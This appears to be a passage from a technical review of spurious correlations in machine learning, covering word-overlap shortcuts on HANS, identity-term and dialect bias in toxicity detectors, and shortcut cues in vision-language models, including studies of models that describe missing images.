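The original failure has gone in GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI and the strongest model with a published HANS score among recent studies. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave it instructions but no worked examples, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailments, so even if GPT-4o got all of those right, it must have got at least 64% of the non-entailments right. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT-base again. It scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the pairs, so it got only about 7% of the non-entailments right.

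GPT-4o still got nearly a fifth of HANS wrong, and another result in the paper suggests that word overlap caused some of these errors. When Min and colleagues added a diagram-like description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often, and its score on HANS rose to 87%. More "non-entailment" answers can raise the score only if GPT-4o had been wrongly labeling some of the overlapping pairs as entailment. But the same addition lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI from 91% to 75%. The researchers conclude that the descriptions exaggerated superficial differences between sentences, so the gain on HANS did not reflect better understanding.

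Two further reasons call for caution about the 82%. First, HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4o's training data may have included parts of it. Second, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on hundreds of thousands of MultiNLI pairs, which taught it that overlap means entailment, but they only gave GPT-4o instructions. Some of the improvement may come from skipping fine-tuning on the biased dataset rather than from the larger model.

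Small models still do worse than larger ones on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, even with worked examples in the prompt. Amplifying the parts of the network that process certain grammatical relations raised the score to 54.9%. A model that follows the overlap rule and one that guesses would both score near 50% overall, so these results are not clear evidence that the model follows the rule.

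BERT still has this problem as severely as before under standard training, and recent corrections only partly solve it. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts in text classifiers and then corrects for the ones it can verify. The method raised BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailments with high word overlap from 9.5% to 54.3%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about one point. The 54.3% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of almost 19 points, so a developer could not rely on reaching it. A simpler search for single words associated with a label reached 40.1% in one run, but it could not find cues that combine both sentences, such as the ratio of their lengths.

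Fine-tuning on MultiNLI may cause similar errors in newer models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. A new training method improved their HANS scores, mostly on the non-entailments, where the overlap rules fail. Ordinary fine-tuning must therefore have left room for improvement on those pairs.

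The evidence for an overlap effect outside HANS is weaker. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on inferences from metaphors and found that they mostly did better on the original pairs than on paraphrased ones, which share fewer words. But accuracy was also lower on longer sentences, and a paraphrase can make an inference harder in other ways. To separate these explanations, a test would have to vary the overlap while keeping length and difficulty the same, as HANS does with its templates.

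## Toxicity detectors that react to the names of social groups

Word cues do more harm when a classifier helps decide what people may publish. Websites use toxicity detectors, programs that score how abusive a comment is, because they receive more comments than their staff can read. One of the best known is Perspective API, a public service from Google's Jigsaw unit. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Perspective's model did well on the test set, and the Jigsaw team audited the human raters' labels for accuracy. Users still found that the model gave high scores to harmless comments that named a social group. In an example from a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, "I am a lesbian" received a toxicity score of 0.51 and "I am a man" received 0.2.

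### How "gay" became a cue

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) traced the problem to word frequencies. They studied a convolutional network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

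| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Share of comments with the word that are toxic (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule:

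$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{word}) = P(\text{toxic}) \times \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{toxic})}{P(\text{word})}$$

It assumes that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set. The figures for rare words are rough because 0.03% of the comments is fewer than 40.

Even if every label in this data is correct, a rule that calls every comment containing "gay" toxic is right more often than not. The bias-conflicting examples are the harmless comments containing the word, and there were only about 270 of them. Dixon and colleagues argue that the network could have learned to use context, but that the training data had too few of these comments to make it do so.

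An ordinary test set has the same word frequencies as the training data, so it can hide a detector's reliance on identity terms. To test for this, researchers wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity terms. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless with any term, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic with any term. The templates produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. A detector that ignores the term should have the same error rate for every term.

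To correct the network, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected words. They assumed that published articles are not toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5% of them. Toxic comments tend to be short, so the researchers chose the passages to balance each word separately among short and long texts. A control network received 4,620 random passages instead.

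They measured the remaining bias by adding up how far each term's false-positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the detector flags) lay from the overall rate. The targeted passages reduced this total by 29%, while the random ones increased it by 5%. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, then compared Perspective API's first toxicity model with a later one that used this correction. They paired harmless template sentences containing a given term with toxic ones containing a different term. When the harmless sentence contained "homosexual", the first model scored the toxic sentence higher in only 43% of pairs, worse than guessing, while the later model did so in 91%. For "gay", the figure rose from 57% to 84%.

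When both sentences contained "homosexual", even the first model ranked 98% of pairs correctly. It could tell abuse from harmless speech, but the word raised the scores of both, just as ink raised the scores of moles in the experiment by Winkler and colleagues. A website that uses one threshold for all comments would therefore remove many harmless ones that contain the word.

The correction helped less on real comments. Among those under 100 characters, the later model did better for most groups, but not on comments about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. When Borkan and colleagues included longer comments, the two models differed much less. Most of the text Jigsaw had added was short, and the imbalance had been greatest in short comments.

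### Measuring the problem on real comments

Borkan and colleagues built CivilComments, a collection of 1.8 million online forum comments. Crowd workers rated every comment for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, also marked which identities the comment mentioned. Raters can recognise that a comment mentions homosexuality even when it uses a phrase like "same-sex marriage" instead of a fixed identity term. Overall, 8% of the comments were rated toxic, compared with 14% of those that mention women and 28% of those that mention homosexuality.

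*WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks that test models under changed conditions, turned the identity-labelled comments into a standard test. It uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Comments that mention each identity are split into toxic and non-toxic, giving 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and they exclude comments that mention none. The training and test comments come from different articles.

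With standard training, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% on the worst group. A program that called every comment harmless would also be right 92% of the time on the full collection. DistilBERT's main weakness was its lower accuracy on toxic comments than on harmless ones, which is different from the problem that users of Perspective API had complained about. It caught only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions.

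Giving toxic and harmless comments equal weight raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy to 89.8%. Methods that also accounted for mentions of Black people had worst-group accuracies between 65.6% and 70.0%. The table shows the errors for each identity after training with group DRO using only two groups, toxic and harmless. The first column comes from the group sizes in the test set, and the other two come from the published accuracies.

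| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 28% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Male | 15% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 15% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Female | 14% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The more often comments about a group are toxic, the more often the model flags harmless comments about it. When comments about a group are rarely toxic, the model tends to miss more of the abuse. We would expect both patterns from a model that treats a comment's mention of a group as evidence of whether it is toxic. But harmless comments about race may be harder to judge, for instance because they come from angrier arguments. *WILDS* could not separate these explanations because that would have required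 training a model on each group alone, and the groups are too small.

Errors are also hard to measure for groups with few comments. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) drew a test set of 20,000 comments from the full collection, with only 146 in its Black group and 83 in its Jewish group. If a third of the 146 were toxic, an accuracy of 70% on those toxic comments would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

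Newer results with standard training are no better. *UNMASK*, published in 2026, reports an average accuracy of 92.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% for BERT-base. RoBERTa-base did much better than BERT on HANS, but here it reached only 55.7% on the worst group. More pretraining text seems to help a model learn grammar from a few exceptions, but that text may also link some groups with abuse.

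*UNMASK* also provides causal evidence that the models use these cues. It found ten word patterns linked to toxicity, six of which contained identity terms, and used GPT-4o to rewrite comments with one pattern removed at a time. Nine of the ten removals lowered BERT's toxicity score, as predicted. The score should fall when derogatory language, one of the other four patterns, is removed, because it is a legitimate sign of toxicity. A simpler search for the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity returned only insults, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the identity terms.

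Retraining the last layer on groups balanced by these patterns raised worst-group accuracy to about 72% for both models. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, reached 74.0% with BERT, but from a higher baseline of 63.7%, so the two results are not directly comparable. The group with the lowest accuracy can also consist of non-toxic comments. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) examined a classifier that was right on only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people, so it wrongly flagged more than half of them.

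### When the label itself is biased

The detector could learn the wrong rule described so far even if every label were correct, but the labels themselves may also be biased. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English (AAE) were correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets, and examined whether annotators' insensitivity to dialect was responsible. A phrase that is friendly in AAE can look rude to someone who doesn't know the dialect. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or its author identified as African American.

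The cue here is the writer's dialect. *WILDS* covers only mentions of social groups, so a model could do well on all 16 of its evaluation groups and still flag African American English as toxic.

A biased label is harder to correct than a biased cue. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmless and 100 offensive tweets in AAE, and annotators wrongly label 200 of the harmless ones as offensive. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly has 100% accuracy in every group and a measured false-positive rate of zero, yet it flags a fifth of the harmless tweets. A model that judges every tweet correctly agrees with the labels on only 100 of the 300 tweets in the "AAE, offensive" group. Group DRO would give this group more weight and push the model towards the annotators' mistake, as with mislabelled birds in Waterbirds.

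False-positive rates by dialect therefore depend on whose labels count as correct. Sap and colleagues propose changing the labelling process through "dialect and race priming", which makes annotators aware of a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. If annotators then judge the same words differently, the original labels partly reflected their lack of information about the speaker.

These labels are arguably correct under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which is based on a comment's effect on readers. If most readers would leave a discussion because of a comment, it is toxic, whatever the author meant, and a general news site might reasonably care about this. But the definition doesn't specify which readers count. CivilComments settles disagreements by a majority vote of at least ten raters, so if two of ten raters know the dialect, the other eight can outvote them. Adding raters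 from the same population would make the label more stable but not fairer.

The dispute also affects how to interpret the CivilComments results. *WILDS* warns that annotators may disagree more about comments that mention certain groups. If so, part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy comes from the labels, and no training method could close the gap completely.

### Current moderation models

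Large language models can judge whether a comment is toxic without training on a moderation dataset, but their accuracy still varies with the group the comment targets. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a 70-billion-parameter Llama on toxic language aimed at different groups. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the model and the target group. A fine-tuned RoBERTa was the most accurate toxicity classifier, at 79%. Step-by-step reasoning helped the language models very little.

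Ranking the groups by accuracy gives nearly the same order for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The models may have learned similar associations from similar text, or the labels for some groups may be less reliable. Accuracy did not follow the number of examples per group, so small samples are probably not the main reason for the differences between groups. But these figures combine false alarms with missed abuse, so they do not show that the names of the groups caused the errors.

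Perspective API's developers have since replaced its older models. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports that a newer design has a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the *WILDS* test than DistilBERT trained with group DRO. The researchers had fine-tuned the new model on CivilComments, so the result does not describe the version that websites use.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity detectors on a test built to represent the views of different communities, and Perspective API had the lowest average accuracy, at 58.6%. Some of its errors may be disagreements between two sets of raters, but the communities it is supposed to protect would still experience them as errors. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, were the best of the existing systems. Fine-tuning on the new dataset improved a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by 9.5%. All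 the models did worse when they had to take the surrounding conversation into account.

### What each kind of error costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what a website does with the score. Dixon and colleagues consider a detector that scores every comment containing "gay" above the toxicity threshold. If the site deletes such comments, people can no longer discuss the subject there. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, comments containing the word appear sooner than others. If the site publishes all reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may affect no one.

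Different measures of fairness can give conflicting results for the same detector. In the *WILDS* table, a harmless comment is almost four times as likely to be flagged if it mentions Black people as if it mentions Christians. But about 43% of the flagged comments that mention Black people are harmless, compared with 51% of those that mention Christians. The share is higher for Christians because so few comments about them are toxic. If a site deletes flagged comments, someone who writes about race has more reason to care about the first comparison, while a moderator deciding how far to trust a flag would look at the second.

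Reducing false alarms can also let more abuse through. *UNMASK* tested its patterns in a correction that discounts whatever a simple model can predict from the cues alone. Compared with the same correction based on a list of insults, this version made BERT more accurate on all eight harmless groups and less accurate on all eight toxic ones. People whose posts had been wrongly blocked would then see more of the abuse aimed at them. Worst-group accuracy treats false alarms and missed abuse as equally bad, though a site for teenagers and a political forum might weigh them differently.

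Toxic comments that name no social group are also bias-conflicting examples. One in CivilComments tells another user to learn to write a coherent sentence. A detector that relies on identity terms is less likely to give this comment a high score, and the 16 evaluation groups would not reveal the failure because they exclude comments that mention no identity. A developer would have to separately measure the share of such comments that the detector misses.

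Sending a detector's uncertain cases to human moderators may not correct its errors on comments that name social groups. *WILDS* cites research from 2021 which found that letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure can make its accuracy on minority groups even worse. A detector that has learned to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse can be confident when it is wrong, and a moderator would never see those comments.

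## Models that answer questions about pictures

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question about it. The question changes from one example to the next, so it can contain the spurious cue. Early VQA systems learned that the answer to "what sport" is usually "tennis". A system that always gave that answer, ignoring the picture, would be right about tennis matches and wrong about every other sport. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) mentions a similar tendency to answer "yes" to questions that start with "Do you see". People presumably ask that mostly about things that are in the picture, so "yes" is usually correct.

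### Breaking the link between question and answer

Researchers call these correlations language priors, because the wording of the question predicts the answer without the picture. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) tried to weaken them with pairs of similar pictures for which the same question has different answers. For example, one picture might show a tennis match and the other a baseball game. As with Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments, a system that uses only the question gets at most one of each pair right. Systems trained on the older, unbalanced data were less accurate on the balanced pairs.

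The pairs don't remove the prior completely. If every pair about sport had "tennis" as one answer and a different sport each time as the other, "tennis" would still be right half the time, far more often than any other answer.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2018) introduces VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), a dataset that reuses existing questions and pictures but divides them so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Suppose tennis is the answer to 60% of the sport questions in training and 10% of those in the test. A system that always answers "tennis" to these questions would score 60% on a test with the same answer frequencies as training, but only 10% on this one. Existing systems were much less accurate on VQA-CP, even though they received the picture along with the question. However, a developer who knows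 that the frequencies change could score well by making a system avoid the most common training answers, a strategy that also ignores the picture.

Wu and colleagues use the cue itself to correct the answer. They run a model on the full input, then on only the parts of the picture and of the text that should not matter, and subtract a share of those two predictions from the original one:

$$\tilde{p} = p_0 - \alpha p_i - \beta p_t$$

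Here $p_0$ is the prediction from the full input, $p_i$ the prediction from the irrelevant part of the picture and $p_t$ the prediction from the irrelevant part of the text. Suppose a model gives "tennis" a probability of 0.5 and "baseball" 0.4, but would give them 0.7 and 0.1 from the wording alone. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0$, the scores become 0.15 and 0.35, and the answer changes to "baseball".

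Wu and colleagues tested their methods on recognising sarcasm and sentiment. In their sarcasm dataset, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often appeared in sarcastic posts. The subtraction requires running the model three times per answer. They choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a validation set, and if that set shares the training data's correlations, the values that score best on it may subtract very little.

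### From 11,225 errors to 124 correlations

Large vision-language models learn from so much of the web that nobody can rearrange the answer frequencies in their training data or list all the cues it contains. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes and looked for the cues behind them. They tested a 2024 version of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and then filtered its errors.

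| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All questions | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answers wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o attributes the error to a spurious cue | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agree | 194 |
| The cue lowers accuracy on synthetic pictures | 124 |

The last step is a counterfactual test. For example, a model asked about the weather might answer "rainy" when a picture shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine. To test this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write two short descriptions of a sunny scene, one with an umbrella and one without. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched. The researchers kept a correlation if the cue, here the umbrella, lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max.

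The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 original pictures and, for each one, ten synthetic pictures with the same cue. In about a third of the correlations, the cue is an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. In a slightly larger share, the cue is the most prominent thing in the picture. Some of the rest are spurious correlations only in a loose sense. For example, a model may mistake a mannequin for a person simply because the two look alike.

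The table gives the June 2025 scores of some of the 15 models. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same four benchmarks. Guessing would score 40.7%, because many questions have fewer than four options.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Synthetic pictures with the cue | Original hard pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.48% | 50.00% | 29.03% |
| GPT-4o | 82.74% | 47.02% | 15.32% |
| o4-mini | 82.02% | 51.45% | 33.06% |
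| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.56% | 34.60% | 20.16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.79% | 37.42% | 27.42% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 78.79% | 42.90% | 37.10% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 73.06% | 42.58% | 37.90% |

Every model did far worse on the hard pictures than on ordinary questions, and o3, the best on ordinary questions, lost 56 points.

### How the choice of questions lowers the scores

GPT-4o's score of 15.32% on the hard pictures is little guide to its ability, because these are pictures it had already got wrong. It would have scored zero if it always gave the same answers. Choosing the pictures this way also lowers the other models' scores, since a question that one model gets wrong is more likely than average to be difficult for others. Some of the gap must therefore come from this selection, although Yang and colleagues attribute all of it to the cues.

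But difficulty alone should not push a model below chance. Guessing would give a score of around 41%, and o3 scored 29%. A model does worse than guessing only when something steers it toward wrong answers, as a shared cue would. Errors in the answer key would have the same effect, but the human reviewers should have caught most of them.

The synthetic pictures are better evidence because GPT-4o had not already failed on them, but they were also used in the final filter. With ten pictures of each type, a difference of 30 points is only three pictures, and a correlation could pass on any of three models. If a cue had no effect and every model had an independent 50% chance on each picture, the cue would still pass about 34% of the time. This is close to a worst case, and 64% of the candidates passed, so many of the correlations are probably real, though some may have passed by luck. It would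 be most informative to compare the final scores on synthetic pictures with and without the cue, but Yang and colleagues compare the scores with those on ordinary questions.

SpuriVerse does not measure how often spurious correlations cause errors. The 124 correlations represent 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors, but the first filter relied on GPT-4o's explanation of its mistakes and could have missed many. The method also needs questions with known answers. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement for models that search for images by checking which objects or features appear more often in the top results than in the whole collection.

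### Warning the model and training it further

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the other, they warned it that the picture might contain spurious features and told it to describe them first, then answer without using them.

| Model | Instructions | Original hard pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 16.13% | 80.48% |
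| GPT-4o | Step by step | 25.00% | 77.74% |
| GPT-4o | Warning | 41.94% | 78.55% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Standard | 35.48% | 69.60% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Step by step | 33.06% | 70.48% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Warning | 50.00% | 69.35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Standard | 37.90% | 70.24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Step by step | 37.90% | 74.68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Warning | 51.61% | 72.18% |

The warning raised accuracy on the hard pictures by 14 to 26 points and hardly changed it on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues consider this a moderate improvement, since the best result is only 11 points above chance. But the warning is easy to add and can be used without knowing the cue.

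Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues divided the correlations into training, validation and test sets, so the test cues did not occur in training. The table shows averages over five such divisions.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama: hard pictures | Llama: ordinary questions | Qwen: hard pictures | Qwen: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.60% | 73.44% | 35.20% | 81.20% |
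| Original hard pictures | 59.20% | 66.48% | 45.60% | 81.36% |
| Synthetic pictures with the cue | 80.00% | 56.80% | 78.40% | 67.20% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.80% | 71.20% | 34.40% | 79.84% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.20% | 64.72% | 64.80% | 74.48% |

Training on synthetic pictures with the cue roughly doubled accuracy on cues absent from training, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to use the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy on ordinary questions because they had previously used shortcuts to answer them.

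The same results could also occur if a model learned to reject whichever answer seems most obvious, because every synthetic training picture contains something that suggests a wrong answer. This would improve accuracy on the hard pictures but reduce it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, BERT similarly began to treat passive premises as a sign of non-entailment. Testing the fine-tuned models on the synthetic pictures without the misleading cue would help separate the two explanations, because a model that uses the whole scene should still do well.

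Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often such pictures occur. Qwen gains 43.2 points on hard pictures and loses 14.0 on ordinary ones, so it breaks even when hard pictures make up about a quarter of all questions. For Llama, the break-even share is about 30%. Adding ordinary questions to the training set lowers these shares to 19% and 23%. All four shares are far above the 0.2% of benchmark questions that passed the filters, though that figure probably underestimates how common hard pictures are. As with group DRO on Waterbirds, the training makes sense mainly when errors on the rare examples are especially harmful.

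### Miscounting altered objects

SpuriVerse uses cues that usually go with an answer, whereas Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used facts that almost always hold, such as chickens having two legs. They took pictures of familiar subjects, changed one detail and asked models to count. A picture of a chicken with three legs is a bias-conflicting example, because a model that relies on recognising the chicken will answer two instead of three.

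Image generators produced the animal and logo pictures, and computer code produced the others. All of them were reviewed by hand. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table averages the results of five models available in May 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12% |
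| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Logos | Stripes, circles or other elements changed | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) sets | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | Answer reversed in half the pictures | 50.87% |
| Average | | 17.05% |

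All five models answered every question about unaltered pictures of the familiar subjects correctly. When the pictures were altered, 75.70% of the models' answers matched the usual answer for the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet miscounted the legs of every altered animal.

The 17.05% average slightly overstates the models' accuracy because it includes the optical illusions. These have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%, and half of the pictures are unaltered. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%. Without the illusions, the overall average falls to 11.4%.

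Results on the patterned grids suggest that poor counting is part of the problem. A third of the answers were wrong in a way that looks like ordinary miscounting. Another 43% matched what the surrounding cells would predict, even though Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so the models could not have memorised them. On the animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs, whereas a model that merely counted badly would have made more varied mistakes. *CounterCount* (2026), which extends this kind of test to newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, also scores answers that match the usual count separately from other errors.

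People given limited time did much better than the models and counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, although a person might also hesitate over a five-legged puma and assume that the picture is faulty. The models also failed when asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or its equivalent for the other subjects, answering correctly for all the original pictures but only 25.11% of the altered ones.

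### Why the models give the stock answer

Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and lowered the share of stock answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Accuracy rose by only about half as much as stock answers fell, so the models often replaced the stock answer with another wrong one. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", at the top of the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Both results fit the explanation that recognising the subject triggers the stock answer.

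Vo and colleagues also examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, to find out which stage causes it to miscount legs. The model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which produces the answer. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output to distinguish four-legged animals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, because it answered "4" for nearly every five-legged animal. Even at the last layer of the language model, a linear classifier could tell the animals apart with 89.08% accuracy.

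Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides that evidence with memorised knowledge. This resembles the results of last-layer retraining, where networks had useful features but did not rely on them. However, the linear classifier was trained on thousands of pictures for this one task. An image generator made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg.

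A control experiment with plain rectangles avoids the editing problem because code drew both versions. The classifier distinguished four rectangles from five with 99.42% accuracy, compared with 65.52% for the full model. The full model therefore failed to use much of the information available to the classifier, even without a memorised fact to mislead it, although it did better than on animals.

Accuracy rose to about 40% as the models' reasoning got longer, then declined with further reasoning. This is a correlation, and models may reason for longer about harder pictures. o3 did not use any reasoning in 36% of cases. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, it used them on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by about two points. Telling the models to rely only on the picture or to check their answers raised accuracy by two to three points, much less than the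 warning did on SpuriVerse.

Models with explicit training in counting did better, averaging 36.02%. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tested whether such training carries over to other subjects by training two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method. Accuracy on the other subjects improved by smaller amounts and less consistently. The training taught the models something about counting legs, but it did not teach them to check pictures against prior knowledge in general.

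Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Vo and colleagues report similar failures for GPT-5 and Grok 4, both released in the summer of 2025. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) used a different set of altered pictures and found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, while that of Claude Sonnet 4, another 2025 model, fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Showing the original and altered pictures together partly helped many models, but it lowered the accuracy of the open model Gemma 3 12B by 8 points. The GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scores on altered pictures are much higher than the 17% in Vo and colleagues' test, but the tests use different subjects and questions, so the difference does not show that models have improved.

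### Answering without a picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image or mentioning that it was missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, they described the missing picture without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. The paper calls such a description a mirage. When given a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions.

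The descriptions were detailed. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The paper is a March 2026 preprint and had not been peer-reviewed when *Live Science* reported on it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a skin photograph, heart trace, brain scan, chest X-ray and tissue slide, 200 times each, without supplying the images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall, including melanoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment. The request for a diagnosis seems to have acted as a cue for disease, probably because medical pictures on the web more often show a disease than a healthy patient, though the study did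 not examine the training data.

The prompts for this experiment stated that one image was attached, to imitate the information that software sends with a real upload. The test therefore reasonably approximates an upload that fails unnoticed, but not a user forgetting to attach the picture. The models described nonexistent pictures less often in their chat interfaces than through developer APIs, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

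### What a benchmark score without pictures means

Asadi and colleagues tested the same models on six benchmarks of visual understanding with the pictures removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with pictures. These figures are not corrected for guessing. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, includes yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would be right 50% of the time. That is 62.5% of the accuracy of a model that scores 80% with pictures.

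The table applies this adjustment to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks, using the number of questions it answered correctly without pictures. The last column compares how far above chance the model scored with and without pictures, assuming four options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the others.

| Benchmark | Without pictures (calculated) | With pictures | Share of accuracy kept | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
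|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |

Even after the adjustment, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its advantage over guessing, which is a serious weakness in benchmarks meant to measure visual understanding. Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them. Their own counts don't fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32.1%) without pictures and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points, though the counts may come from a separate run.

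Some of the accuracy without pictures is legitimate, because a medical question may give the patient's age and symptoms, which a doctor would use too. But questions can also contain cues with no medical meaning, as a further experiment shows. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists. The comparison with radiologists is unfair because they had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The score reveals a flaw in the benchmark, as the scores of hypothesis-only classifiers did for language inference.

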